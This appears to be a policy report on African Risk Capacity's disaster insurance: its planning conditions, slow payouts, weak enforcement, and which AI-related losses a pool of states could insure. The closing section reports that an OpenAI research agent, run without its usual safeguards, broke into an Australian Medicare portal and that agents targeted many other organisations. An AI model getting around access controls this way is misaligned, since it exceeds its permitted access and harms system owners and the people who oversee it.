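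Clarke and Hill's advice implies that countries should pay for frequent droughts from budgets, reserves or credit and insure only against rare ones. Jamaica had broadly this kind of mix in place before Hurricane Melissa. ARC's early policies instead used insurance, the most expensive of these tools, for some of the most frequent losses.

None of this rules out a planning requirement, because a lender or donor could demand a plan before offering credit or grants. Insurance does have one political advantage. ARC's members set their own planning rules rather than follow a donor's, and once insured they have a contractual right to be paid. A grant fund governed by its recipients could offer much the same, if donors would give up that much control.

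## Does the plan requirement make governments better prepared?

African Risk Capacity (ARC) has probably made governments better at planning for disasters, but there is little sign that the plans get aid to people sooner. The best evidence is the impact assessment that Ward and colleagues published in October 2024 as part of Britain's long evaluation of ARC. They found better plans and coordination, but slow payments and distribution. In most of the cases they could follow to the end, families had begun selling their belongings or eating less before aid came. ARC's approval of the final plan was one of the two biggest causes of the slow payments.

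### What the assessment can show

The assessment covers 19 payouts in 11 countries between 2020 and 2023 (it lists another two without payment dates). Some went to governments and others to aid agencies insured under ARC Replica. Ward and colleagues scored the plans for these payouts, then held 65 interviews and 58 group discussions in Madagascar, Malawi and Mauritania, where they followed five payouts from the plan to the villages.

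The evaluators of African Risk Capacity (ARC) had no control group. They considered comparing ARC's members with countries where ARC does not work, but thought the countries would differ in too many other ways. A large survey of households with and without ARC-funded aid would have cost much more than their budget. Instead, they set out each step by which ARC is supposed to help, and looked for evidence that the step had happened and that ARC had contributed to it.

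A study like this is better at finding failures than at measuring successes. If a family sold its goats in April and the food came in July, we can tell without a control group that the food came too late to save the goats. But if a government plans better than it did ten years ago, the study can't show how much of the change is due to ARC. It provides even less evidence about the effect of ARC's refusal to sell cover without a plan, because every payout in the sample was subject to the same planning rules.

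### Better plans and coordination

Ward and colleagues rated the 11 countries' disaster systems from 1 to 4 on 16 characteristics. The countries did well on analysing risks (an average of 3.4) and on early warning and disaster laws (both 3.0). They did badly on learning from past disasters (1.6), keeping lists of poor households (1.5) and having a strategy for financing disasters (1.4).

These scores are based almost entirely on documents that governments or aid agencies wrote for ARC, so they partly measure skill at writing plans. Fieldwork changed them a little, lowering Malawi's score from 3.1 to 2.9 and raising Mauritania's from 2.1 to 2.4. There are no earlier scores on the same scale, so they cannot show whether a country improved after it joined.

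The interviews are better evidence of change. In Mauritania, an official said the government had not planned its responses to food crises before ARC, and that ARC's process had inspired much of the country's National Response Plan. In Malawi, ARC's technical working group brought ministries together with universities, aid agencies and insurers, and many of the same officials work on the government's other contingency plans. In Madagascar, working with ARC showed officials how slowly the state released money, and they began trying to change the rules. All these changes could help in disasters that ARC doesn't insure.

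However, all three countries had some disaster policies and institutions before they joined ARC, and the World Bank, UN agencies, the Red Cross and foreign governments were also helping them. Malawi's disaster law dates from 1991, and the World Bank supported the country's 2019 disaster financing strategy. Mauritania now has a national fund for food crises, but the World Bank, the World Food Programme (WFP) and the French Development Agency helped set it up, and nobody interviewed mentioned a direct contribution from ARC.

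Even where ARC clearly helped, the evidence does not separate the effect of requiring a plan from the effect of the support that comes with the requirement. ARC trains officials, sets up the working group and guides it through the plan. Mauritania might have written its national plan if ARC had offered the same help and sold it a policy without requiring a plan. But busy officials may take a planning workshop more seriously when their country's insurance depends on the result. Both possibilities are plausible, and I find no test of either in the evaluations.

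### Final plans that were already late

Ward and colleagues also scored 17 Final Implementation Plans from 1 to 4. The plans scored highest for explaining how the chosen activities would reduce the harm from the disaster (3.0). They scored lowest for explaining how officials would find the most vulnerable households (1.3) and make sure that women and marginalised groups benefited equally (1.2).

Ten of the 17 plans scored well for speed because they aimed to deliver aid before the usual response or before the lean season, the months before harvest when families run short of food. The other seven scheduled aid for about the same time as the usual response or later. In four of these, a late trigger or payment had already pushed the dates back. In a few cases, the government had always planned to spend the money at the peak of the lean season.

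ARC therefore approved plans that could not deliver early aid, the main benefit of its insurance. It has little choice at that stage, because rejecting a late plan would delay the aid further. It would do better to require early aid in the Operations Plan, before the state buys cover.

In Malawi, a first plan that was not ambitious enough limited how the government used its 2022 payout. The Operations Plan was aimed at the lean season, so the government used the money then, although food security analysts had found 2.6 million people in crisis before the season began. One official said the government could have spent the money earlier to help farmers grow irrigated crops, but the approved plan did not include that option. This supports the Caribbean argument that a plan can rule out a good use of the money.

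Waiting to spend a payout is sometimes reasonable. Payouts covered 20% of the estimated need on average, and in nine of the 14 plans with enough information they covered 10% or less. ARC assumes that its money will pay for the first weeks of aid and that other money will follow. A government that doubts other money will come may prefer to save a small payout for the worst months.

### From payout to delivery

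ARC aims to pay within 30 days of a payout being triggered. Ward and colleagues counted the days from the end of the season or storm, because ARC cannot calculate a drought payout before the season ends. Even so, only two of the 18 completed payments met the target. One went to an aid agency in Mali and the other to Madagascar's government after a cyclone.

Drought payments took a median of 116 days overall, but those to governments took much longer than those to aid agencies. Going by the dates in the assessment, the median was 164 days for the ten payments to governments and about 64 days for the six to aid agencies. Without the payments affected by basis risk, the medians are 114 and 43 days. The groups are small, and some slow cases had unusual causes, such as the sanctions on Mali. But aid agencies also have to submit plans, so payments that require a plan need not take as long as they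 usually do for governments.

The five payouts that Ward and colleagues studied closely went as follows:

| Who received the payout | Amount | ARC paid | Aid first reached people | Faster than usual aid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi's government, drought | $14.2m | June 2022 | November 2022 | No |
| Mauritania's government, drought | $1.7m | July 2022 | July 2022 | No |
| WFP in Mauritania, drought | $1.1m | March 2022 | May 2022 | Yes, by a month |
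| Madagascar's government, Cyclone Batsirai | $10.7m | March 2022 | February 2022, but most of it 9–10 months after the storm | No |
| WFP in Madagascar, Cyclone Freddy | $0.3m | May 2023 | May 2023 | No |

Only one of the five responses was faster than usual, and a UN agency ran it. None of the three governments delivered aid sooner than would have been expected without insurance.

Four of the five nevertheless met ARC's target of reaching the first people within 120 days of payment. The 120 days exclude any delay before ARC pays, and a government can meet the target by helping a few people quickly. In Madagascar, the president handed out some food and other supplies two days after Cyclone Batsirai, before ARC had confirmed a payout. The government later covered the cost with ARC's money, so the handout counted as meeting the target.

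The longest delays in Malawi and Madagascar came after the governments had been paid. Malawi's register of poor households was out of date, so district councils largely decided who would get help. People disputed the choices, and officials had to stop the programme in some areas. In Madagascar, the treasury was slow to pass the money to the disaster unit, which had to stop work because it could not pay suppliers. Both governments had plans but lacked the working lists and payment systems needed to carry them out.

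ARC's money usually arrived earlier than other funding, according to a summary of the results by Oxford Policy Management, the consultancy running the evaluation. That is an achievement for an insurer, but it made little difference to hungry families if the government still delivered food at the usual time.

### What happened to families

Ward and colleagues could judge the effect on households in four of the five cases. They left out WFP's response to Cyclone Freddy because several cyclones had overlapped. In three of the four, families had already begun eating less, borrowing or selling possessions by the time aid arrived.

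Mauritania is the closest thing to a comparison, since WFP and the government responded to the same drought. WFP gave out cash in May, and recipients said it came just in time. The share using what WFP calls "crisis" measures fell from 28% to 13%, but the share using "urgent" ones stayed at 18%. The government's food came in July and August. In the areas it served, 74–84% of households had borrowed food or money, and 13–36% had sold livestock or other assets.

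Some of this difference is probably due to differences between the areas, and WFP also combined ARC's money with other help. The comparison is not evidence for requiring a plan, because both WFP and the government had one. It does suggest that earlier aid is better, as ARC's founders believed.

In Malawi, a survey of 399 households found that 87% had already taken harmful steps to get food before the aid came. About 19% of recipients had sold livestock or other assets. The aid covered only one or two months of a five-month lean season.

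The outcome was worse in Madagascar, where most of the people who got ARC-funded aid after Cyclone Batsirai waited nine or ten months for it. Within two weeks of the storm, the hardest-hit families were eating rotten fruit and wild roots, some of them poisonous, and people reported deaths. After about five weeks, families began selling assets, including land.

Recipients in all three countries still said the aid had helped them to eat while it lasted, as ordinary emergency aid also does. Clarke and Hill's case for ARC depended on help arriving before families suffered lasting losses, but three of these four payouts came too late.

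### How approval delays the money

The requirement makes officials plan before a disaster, which should help them act faster. But it also stops ARC from paying until a second plan is written, reviewed and approved.

A drought plan goes through the following steps:

1. Officials draft it, often at a workshop that ARC organises.
2. A committee of outside experts comments on it, and the officials respond.
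3. ARC's Peer Review Mechanism considers the revised plan.
4. The Agency's Board has ten days to object.
5. The board of the insurance company approves the payment.

The committees work in English, so plans in French need translating. Several payouts at once can also overload the reviewers. Ward and colleagues found that plans took 60 days on average to go from draft to approval. ARC's company then usually paid within its target of ten working days.

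The payment dates support this. For the 11 drought payments without basis risk problems, the median time was 44 days from the end of the season to the Agency's approval of the plan, and 16 days from there to payment. (The 44 days can be shorter than the 60 because officials may submit a draft before the season ends, and because some draft dates are missing.)

Mauritania is the clearest example of the plan requirement delaying a payment. The insurance company's board approved the payments to WFP and the government on the same day, 25 March 2022. The Agency had already approved WFP's plan, so WFP received its money three days later. The Agency did not approve the government's plan until 11 July, and the government received its money on 19 July, well into the lean season. The same thing happened in Niger, on the same dates. The records do not show whether the governments were slow to write their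 plans or ARC was slow to review them.

Plan approval did not cause every delay. The Agency approved Madagascar's plan for a drought payout in July 2022, but the company's board did not approve the payment until February 2023. Basis risk was the other main cause of delay. After the rainfall data for West Africa proved faulty in 2021, ARC had to negotiate with its reinsurers before it could pay. A better plan would not have helped in that case or in Malawi's dispute of 2015–16.

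#### Would it be safe to drop the second plan?

Ward and colleagues found few major differences between the activities in the final plans and those in the Operations Plans. The second review may be mostly unnecessary, because ARC has already approved nearly everything in it. But governments may also be sticking to the first plan because they know ARC will check the final one. ARC could keep most of that incentive by approving the main options in advance and reviewing only departures from them.

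The assessment similarly advises ARC to cut the number of approvals, consider letting less senior people give them, and approve more at the Operations Plan stage. For cyclones, it suggests that ARC consider dropping the final plan and spending the effort on better scenarios and practice exercises. Oxford Policy Management's *How African countries can maximise value from climate-related disaster insurance* reports that such exercises have already made officials in some countries better prepared.

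Approving more in advance would also make it safer for governments to spend their own money first and repay themselves from the payout, as Malawi did with its grain reserve and Mauritania with its national fund. At present, a government that does this takes a small risk that ARC will reject the activity afterwards.

In its reply to Ward and colleagues in November 2024, ARC only partly agreed that it should speed up approval. It attributed part of the delay to the outside agents who confirm payouts and to the time countries take to write their plans. It also admitted that it tries to have several countries work on their plans together, even when their seasons end at different times, to save money and let them learn from each other. ARC promised to start the process at least a month before the end of a season in which a payout was likely, but it did not promise to remove any of the approvals.

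Starting a month earlier could help a lot when the median wait is 68 days. But under ARC's 2016 criteria, states were already supposed to prepare the plan once a payout looked likely, which could be 60 to 70 days ahead, so the promise to start earlier is partly a promise to follow an existing rule.

On cyclones, ARC agreed with the recommendation and said it had already adopted a shorter final plan that avoids a lengthy approval. An earlier "light" version had worked fairly well after Cyclone Batsirai, when the Agency approved Madagascar's plan in 19 days and the company paid on day 25. It worked less well after Cyclone Freddy a year later, when the Agency took six months to approve the government's plan for a $1.2m payout, and the payment was still incomplete in mid-2024.

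Batsirai also shows that faster approval can achieve little by itself. Madagascar might have received its money about three weeks sooner if it had not needed a final plan, but most people waited nine months or more for help. The larger problem was getting the money from the treasury to the villages.

### What changed in government capacity

According to Ward and colleagues' summary, e-Pact's 2017 report, an earlier part of the evaluation, found that many governments had started with little capacity and kept losing trained staff. They had made some progress but still needed ARC's support. Of the governments studied, only Mauritania had used its first payout to deliver aid faster than usual.

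In 2022, a further report by Hillier, Ward and colleagues found that governments had more and stronger drought plans than before they worked with ARC. Twenty countries used ARC's drought model as one source of information when planning their responses. This is the best evidence that planning has improved, and it fits the 2024 findings.

The evidence on whether the improvement lasts is much weaker. The 2022 evaluation found that governments often lost new skills when the officials who had learned them left. Most countries expected to need ARC's help for several more years. ARC knew how many people it had trained but had no system for measuring whether their governments had become more capable.

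Officials made the same complaint in interviews in late 2023, saying that a ministry might transfer someone within months of their training and that ARC's trainers often came for only a few days. Written plans are less affected by this turnover. Officials in Mauritania valued theirs partly because it gave new staff something to work from. ARC requires states to renew the Operations Plan every two years, which probably helps because it gives each new group of officials a reason to learn the process.

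Governments have not become reliably faster. The 2022 evaluation found that ARC paid on time but distribution started late in more than half the cases. In the later sample, ARC's payments were usually late, while four of the five responses met the 120-day target. The samples are too small to show a trend. But Mauritania's government was slower with its 2022 payout than with its first, despite eight more years of working with ARC. The faulty rainfall data explain part of the delay, but having more plans did not make up for it.

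#### One payout in Senegal

A pilot study in 2020 and 2021 traced Senegal's large payout for the 2019 drought down to households. The government and the Start Network, a group of aid organisations, held matching policies. Ward and colleagues report that both received their money on time but used it six to nine months late, by which point the government had merged its drought response into its COVID-19 relief.

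Still, between 73% and 90% of recipients, depending on the question and the provider, said the food had let them avoid harmful steps such as selling animals. But the researchers did not survey people who had received nothing, so it is hard to know what recipients would have done without the food. Families who got larger cash transfers, or help from another source as well, were more likely to have enough to eat, so the amount of aid may matter as much as the quality of the plan.

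The study also gives reason not to judge preparedness by what a government has in place. By then Senegal had better systems for choosing recipients, but the government did not use them, nor did it choose people in the way its plan described. Working with ARC had improved coordination and the analysis of drought risk but had done little to speed up the release of public money.

### Is the Caribbean pool faster?

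CCRIF pays within 14 days, while ARC's median drought payment took 116. ARC's cyclone payments are a fairer basis for judging how much delay the plan requirement adds, because a drought unfolds over months and a hurricane or cyclone in a day or two. The two completed cyclone payments took 25 and 71 days, which is 11 and 57 days longer than CCRIF's target. In the slower case, Madagascar's government took a month to approve WFP's plan before it went to ARC.

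The 14 days also cover only the time until the money reaches the treasury, and in Madagascar the longest delay began at that point. CCRIF has no equivalent public evaluation that follows its payouts to households. ARC's failures are known partly because it allowed such scrutiny, an openness that Ward and colleagues describe as unique among the regional pools.

### A comparison that would isolate the condition

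ARC supplies insurance, training and a planning requirement together, so a good test would vary only the requirement. Suppose 20 new members got the same training and offer of cover, and ARC drew lots to decide which ten needed an approved plan before buying. The other ten could choose whether to write one. Apart from chance, any difference in preparedness between the groups would then be due to the requirement. The test would also show how many states the requirement deterred from buying insurance.

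To measure success, the researchers could run the same surprise exercise in every country after two years. They should not use the quality of the plans, since the first group would have to write them. In the exercise, officials would learn that an imaginary payout had arrived, and outside observers would time how long they took to release the money, produce an up-to-date list of households and line up a supplier. The researchers would not have to wait for a disaster. But with ten states in each group, the study could detect only a large difference, and ARC's members might object to different rules for different states.

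Testing the final plan alone would be easier. ARC could choose half of its policies at random and pay them based on the Operations Plan, without waiting for the final plan, then compare how long the money and the aid took to arrive between the two groups. At the 2020–2023 rate, ARC would make about 20 payouts in three years. That might be enough to detect whether payments arrived a month or two sooner, but probably not whether fewer families had to sell their animals.

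## Can a pool hold a sovereign state to its plan?

African Risk Capacity (ARC) can punish a government that ignores its plan, mainly by refusing to insure it again. But ARC often lacks the reports it needs to prove a breach, and most of the people who decide on the penalty come from the states it insures. No case has turned up in which ARC withdrew a certificate over a broken plan or withheld a payout because of misuse. There may still have been one, since a private warning or a quietly lapsed certificate would leave little public trace.

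### Does a condition on insurance override sovereignty?

The argument for a voluntary pool is that states are free to refuse its terms. A state that refuses to write a plan gets no cover, so it is in the same position as before the pool existed. Under ARC's founding treaty, as published by African Risk Capacity (2024), a member can also leave by giving written notice. The withdrawal takes effect a year later, and any policy the state has already bought stays valid.

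This argument is strong before a sale but weaker afterwards. Once a government has paid its premium and a drought has triggered the policy, ARC is holding back a payout that the government has bought. A minister with hungry voters could reasonably call that pressure. ARC's best reply is that the government accepted the terms in advance and had a say in them. Ministers from the member states make the rules in ARC's Conference of the Parties, by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

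A state that thinks ARC has misapplied the treaty can take the dispute to the Conference, and then to three arbitrators whose decision is binding. This protects states from arbitrary treatment, but it is slow. The two sides have three months to form the tribunal before either can ask the chair of the African Union Commission to appoint the missing arbitrators, and in Clarke and Hill's account of a drought, families are already eating less three months after the harvest.

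### Would members punish one another?

The opposite worry is that the pool may be too weak to hold members to their plans, because it needs members and those members govern it.

ARC's treaty partly supports this worry. The Governing Board, which would decide on a penalty, has seven regular voting members, and five of them must come from states that hold ARC insurance at the time of the election. The chair of the African Union Commission appoints the other two, an insurance specialist and an expert on food security and disasters. If the Board cannot reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds majority, or at least five votes, so any three members can block a penalty. Board members serve in a personal capacity, which should help. But e-Pact described them in 2017 as government officials, and each may expect their own country to come before the Board one day.

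The pool has also been small. Only three governments were insured in 2018/19, so expelling one that paid an average premium would have cost ARC a third of its sovereign premiums. An election that season would have had to fill all five seats from those three countries.

When one member misuses a payout, it costs the others little. In an ordinary mutual insurer, a careless member makes more claims and everyone's premiums go up. But a parametric payout is the same size whether the government spends it well or badly, so the other members lose only if the misuse drives donors away. That risk grew after 2019, when donors began paying a large share of the premiums.

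ARC shows signs of leniency towards its customers. e-Pact found that it had been flexible about premium deadlines, which may have discouraged governments from paying on time. If ARC is flexible about its own income, it seems unlikely to be strict about a timetable for food aid. Membership fees are a similar case. Paying them is a condition of the certificate, but according to African Risk Capacity's *Interim ARC Management Response/Action Plan* (2022), the members approved them only "in principle" in April 2022, almost ten years after the treaty opened for signature. The same document gave high priority to removing the "process obstacles" that kept countries out of the pool. ARC did not name the obstacles, but getting a plan approved is one of the longer steps a state has to complete.

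ARC's two halves have also become less separate. An Agency that loses no premium by rejecting a plan can be stricter than an insurer. But according to the African Union's *Activity Report of the African Risk Capacity Agency* (2019), the boards of the Agency and the insurance company agreed in September 2018 on an option that would let ARC function as a single entity. By 2022 a Group Board was overseeing both. This may have made ARC easier to run, since the two halves had worked together badly, but it also brings the people who judge plans closer to the people who have to sell insurance.

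Donors have been tougher on ARC than ARC seems to have been on its members. e-Pact reported that in mid-2017 a major donor put the ARC Agency under a performance improvement plan. The donor had the stronger position because ARC needed its money, and a pool rarely has that kind of leverage over its members.

### The sanctions

ARC's penalties depend on when the problem comes to light. The criteria that African Risk Capacity issued in 2016 provide for the following:

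| Problem | What ARC can do | How the state can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The Operations Plan falls short | Reject it, or approve only some activities | Resubmit it as often as necessary |
| The state fails a condition at the two-yearly review | Give written notice that it will withdraw the certificate | Meet the condition by the Board's deadline |
| The state breaks the Compliance Rules when it spends a payout | Withdraw the certificate immediately | Cure the breach, or wait for a period that the Board sets |
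| A payout falls due after ARC has withdrawn the certificate | Put the money in escrow, an account the state cannot draw on | Follow the steps in the Compliance Rules |

A state that loses its certificate also stops being a member of the insurance company. The Board usually makes the final decision on a breach, but some cases go to the Conference of the Parties.

The right to cure a breach makes the system easier for governments to accept, and it suits honest mistakes. If a ministry sends food to the wrong district, ARC would rather see it send food to the right one than lose its insurance. But some breaches can't be cured, such as failing to deliver food before the lean season.

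The Conference adopted the Compliance Rules in 2013. ARC's other documents describe them only in outline. ARC explained in 2017 that the rules were for use after a government had finished spending its payout. ARC learned from the first payouts, for the 2014 drought in the Sahel, that this was too late. Its staff could see governments departing from their plans but had no agreed way to respond, so the Board added a Mid-implementation Review Mechanism. The mechanism is meant to treat all countries alike, help governments correct course, and show staff which problems to take to the Board.

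Gentle pressure can work. After one of the early payouts, the Secretariat wrote to a government about the importance of meeting ARC's deadlines. Officials there who already wanted to act quickly used the letter to help persuade their colleagues that procedures should be faster. A letter would probably do less if the whole government preferred to spend the money on something else.

### How likely does punishment have to be?

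Most of these penalties apply to future insurance, because the government has usually spent the money by the time anyone finds a breach. Whether they deter misuse depends on how much the government values that insurance and how likely the misuse is to be caught.

Take the earlier example of a state that values its cover at $3m a year and pays $2m for it. Losing its certificate for two years costs it $2m. Suppose it has just received a payout, and by spending part of it on something outside the plan it could gain $1.5m in benefits that it cares about. If *p* is the chance that ARC discovers the breach and punishes it, the government will keep to the plan when

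*p* × $2m ≥ $1.5m,

so *p* has to be at least 75%. If donors pay half of the premium, the state loses $4m instead, and 38% is enough. Subsidies therefore make the penalty stronger as well as making the plan more attractive in the first place.

No value of *p* is high enough for a government that does not intend to renew. Malawi left the pool after the 2015/16 season and received its delayed payout in January 2017. While Malawi was spending the money, ARC's only threat was to exclude it from the pool, which it had already left. ARC still had some control beforehand through its approval of the Final Implementation Plan, but e-Pact had concerns about how transparently and how well Malawi and Mauritania updated those plans.

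### The missing reports

ARC's guidelines tell governments that receive a payout to send monthly progress updates and a final report, and to undergo an independent evaluation of how they carried out the plan. In their 2024 assessment, Ward and colleagues found that no such documents were available for most of the payouts in their sample. They concluded that ARC's reporting and monitoring system had not worked as intended.

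Missing reports are not evidence of misuse. In the countries they visited, Ward and colleagues found that governments had carried out the kinds of activity in their plans. Responses were generally late, by between a month and more than a year and a half, and in two of the five cases the government or agency did not choose recipients the way the plan described. One response switched from cash to maize because market conditions had changed, and the evaluators thought the switch was an improvement.

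These examples show why ARC needs the reports before it can punish anyone. It has to know what the government did, when, and for whom, so that it can compare this with the plan and decide whether any difference was justified. A bank statement shows that money left the treasury, but not who received the food or whether a switch to maize made sense. Without monthly updates, ARC also has little to review while the work is under way.

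The gap also discourages honest reporting. A government that reports choosing the wrong households gives ARC grounds to act against it. If a government that reports nothing faces no consequence, not reporting is safer, especially for a government that has misused the money.

ARC has known about the problem since its first payouts. Its government coordinators worked in the capitals and often had only figures from field stations, with no explanation of why deliveries differed from the plan. Much of what the Secretariat knew came from personal contacts. ARC only began to build its own monitoring staff in 2017. In 2018, four years after selling its first policies, it was still drafting its monitoring guidelines and procedure manual.

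The early evidence is more encouraging. Auditors check how governments have used a payout after they have spent it, according to a document on the website of the UNFCCC, the UN's climate change body. African Risk Capacity (ARC) reported in 2017 that the audits had found governments' work largely in line with their plans, including the areas they covered, how they chose recipients and the kind of help they gave. The main departures were delays. But this is ARC's own summary of a handful of payouts, and ARC credits the result partly to its constant contact with the governments. That contact may have become harder to maintain as payouts became more frequent.

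African Risk Capacity's *ARC Management Response/Action Plan* (2024) accepted the evaluators' findings but included no action to obtain the missing reports. In a single recommendation, Ward and colleagues had asked for faster approval of the final plans and for guidance and templates that made governments more clearly accountable for monitoring. The only action ARC listed in response was to start work on the final plans earlier. A $6m grant from the African Development Bank may help. According to allAfrica, it will pay for training in monitoring and evaluation, among other things.

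#### When a full report would not settle the matter

Some departures from a plan are hard to judge even with all the facts. Malawi received $311,000 from an ARC policy that pays out on a forecast of drought, then held the money while it waited for $3.06m from its main drought policy. Zodiak Malawi's *Malawi Yet to Use US$311,000 ARC Payout as Govt Awaits Full Insurance* reports that Dixie Kampani, a senior agriculture official, argued that spending the two sums together would be more efficient. Forecast-based payouts are meant to help people before the harm is done, so waiting seems to defeat their purpose. But a separate programme for such a small sum might have spent much of it on administration. A board would find it hard to call the delay misuse, though it undermines the policy more than buying the wrong kind of grain would.

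### The International Health Regulations: a duty without a reward

The International Health Regulations are a comparison case in which states promise to prepare but get nothing specific in return. This World Health Organization (WHO) treaty binds almost every country and requires each to build certain capacities for outbreaks, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. WHO does not pay states for complying or fine them for failing. The current version of the treaty took effect in June 2007 and gave states five years to build these capacities.

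By the June 2012 deadline, only 42 of 193 states reported having the required capacities. Most of the rest asked for two more years. In 2014, 64 states reported having them, 81 asked for a further extension, and 48 did not tell WHO what they intended to do. By then, Ebola was spreading in West African countries that had accepted the same duties.

No equally simple figure exists for today, because WHO now asks states to score themselves on a scale without a pass mark. The world average in the early 2020s was about 65 out of 100, which suggests that many countries still fall well short of what they agreed to have in place by 2012.

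The lack of a reward is probably part of why the regulations failed. But many governments also lacked the money and staff, and insurance would not have supplied either. ARC's members had a reward for planning and still had out-of-date lists of poor households.

How compliance with the regulations is checked is more useful to a pool. At first, WHO relied on governments to report on themselves. In 2016, after Ebola, it added Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts visit a country, review its capacities with national officials and agree on scores from 1 to 5. The visits are voluntary, but more than 100 countries had accepted one within about four years. States will evidently let outsiders inspect their preparations when a low score carries no penalty, but they might be less open if it meant losing their insurance.

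Even external scores can mislead. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between these scores and how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died of it early in the pandemic. This may be partly because countries with better laboratories recorded more of their deaths. But experts who visit for a week can also count laboratories much more easily than they can predict whether a government will act on test results.

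Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee to help states carry out the regulations, and its terms describe it as "non-punitive". Nearly 20 years after the regulations took effect, the states still preferred not to give anyone the power to punish them.

### World Bank credit: a condition checked in advance

The World Bank's contingent credit for disasters, usually called a Cat DDO, is closer to ARC because it offers money in return for preparation. A government can normally draw on the credit once it has declared an emergency. To qualify, the government needs sound economic policies and a disaster risk management programme that satisfies the Bank. The programme can include new laws, stronger agencies, building rules and plans for financing disasters, so it covers far more than how to spend the loan. The Bank reviews progress periodically and can consider it when the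 government asks to renew the credit.

The Bank makes its main check before the disaster and does not ask for a detailed spending plan once the emergency begins. The Philippines, for example, arranged a $500m credit in September 2011 and drew all of it after a tropical storm that December. ARC's process would be more like the Bank's if it moved more of its checks to the first plan, as its evaluators have suggested.

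There is little evidence that the Bank's condition makes countries better prepared. Borrowers have adopted disaster laws and strategies, but many were probably already working on them. The Philippines passed its main disaster law in May 2010, more than a year before the Bank approved the loan. Talks about the loan may have encouraged later reforms, but there seems to be no study comparing borrowers with similar countries that had no such credit. As with ARC, it is easier to show that governments produced the documents than that they responded better to the next disaster.

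The Bank can also refuse a state more easily than ARC can, because it has many other borrowers and does not need any one of them to keep the scheme running. ARC depends on each of its members. Losing an ARC certificate is also a weaker threat because the state could turn to the Bank instead.

### What outsiders can verify

The written plan is the easiest thing for outsiders to check. Before selling a policy, ARC can see whether the plan names the officials in charge, sets a timetable and explains how the money will reach the districts. It can do this at low cost and without entering the country. But a plan can still rely on an outdated register of poor households, as Malawi's did in 2022.

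An exercise tests more, because observers can time how fast officials release money and produce a list of households, then telephone a sample of the people on the list to check its accuracy. WHO already encourages countries to run simulation exercises but does not require them. A surprise exercise is better evidence because governments can rehearse for one they know is coming, but a sovereign state has to agree to it first. Exercises also provide little evidence of whether ministers would release the money in a real drought before anyone is visibly starving.

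Performance in a real disaster is the best evidence, but it comes too late for the people that disaster harmed. Some of it is also hard for outsiders to check. Bank records can show when a ministry received the money, and delivery notes can show when food reached a district. Finding out whether the poorest families got the food requires a survey, and judging whether it kept them from selling their animals is harder still. Local people can do some of the checking. During the 2014/15 payout in Mauritania, an informal campaign among journalists told people that relief was coming and tracked its delivery, according to African Risk Capacity. Local checking also raises fewer sovereignty problems, because the government answers to its own citizens.

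ARC could start by acting on missing reports, the one breach that anyone can verify. CCRIF already requires its members to report within six months of a payout, and ARC rechecks every state's certificate every two years. If ARC refused to renew a certificate until the state's final report had arrived, its Board could act without first judging how the government had treated its poor.

Governments could still file false reports, so ARC would have to audit some reports at random. In the example above, losing the certificate costs a state $2m. If ARC audited one payout in four, the expected penalty for a breach would be at most $0.5m, even if every audit uncovered the truth and the Board always imposed the penalty. Audits would therefore deter only breaches worth less than that to the government.

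## Which AI losses could a pool of states insure?

A pool of states could probably insure one kind of AI loss fairly well: the cost of coping while an attack has shut down a public service. A fault that hits every member on the same day would be much harder to cover, and no pool could insure a catastrophe that ruined its members and their reinsurers together. A loss suits a pool if it does not strike all the members at once, outsiders can confirm it, someone can estimate how often it will happen, and a payout would help.

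| Loss | Strikes members separately? | Visible to outsiders? | Possible to price? | Would fast cash help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a public service | Often, unless attackers use a shared flaw | Yes, if the service stops | Roughly, from past cyberattacks | Yes |
| Autonomous agent breaches a state system | Partly, since one company's agents may breach many states | Perhaps not for months | Not yet | Little, if the damage is small |
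| Failure in a widely used AI model | No | Only if the model stops working altogether | Poorly | Yes, but every member needs it at once |
| Catastrophe that leaves no solvent insurer | No | Yes | No | Nobody could pay it |

Costa Rica had a loss of the first kind in 2022, though it didn't involve AI. The criminal gang Conti broke into the computer systems of the finance ministry and other agencies. The tax and customs systems stayed down for weeks, and customs officers went back to paper. A quick payout could have funded technicians and extra staff, much as CCRIF's money pays for road crews after a hurricane.

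The premium is harder to set, because AI is changing how often such attacks can happen. The number of software vulnerabilities found in 2026 was on track to roughly double the previous year's record, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). A premium based on the attacks of 2022 to 2025 could easily be too low, and an insurer that knows this will charge extra for the uncertainty.

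### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. The agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament:

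| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
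| 19 September | The news had reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |

Few people seem to have been harmed. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers, and moved the data to more secure systems.

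No figure has turned up for what the breach cost Australia. The government had to pay for the investigation, the repairs, a taskforce and a review that made 18 recommendations. The only published cost is the more than $500,000 a day that OpenAI was spending to search its records for this and other incidents, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

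The breach would have made a poor insurance claim. CCRIF's 14-day payment target would have passed on 3 July, ten weeks before anyone in the Australian government knew there was a loss. A pool could count from the date of discovery instead, but the cost would probably still have been below any sensible attachment point. Australia also needed a prompt warning rather than cash, and the government now plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly".

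Breaches by agents may also be less independent than they look. OpenAI found that its agents had broken into a New South Wales government website in the same month, and notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had targeted them. Some of those notices may concern data that was meant to be public, so not every notice necessarily reflects a break-in. But if one company's training produces an agent that gets around access controls, copies of that agent can do so in many countries within weeks.

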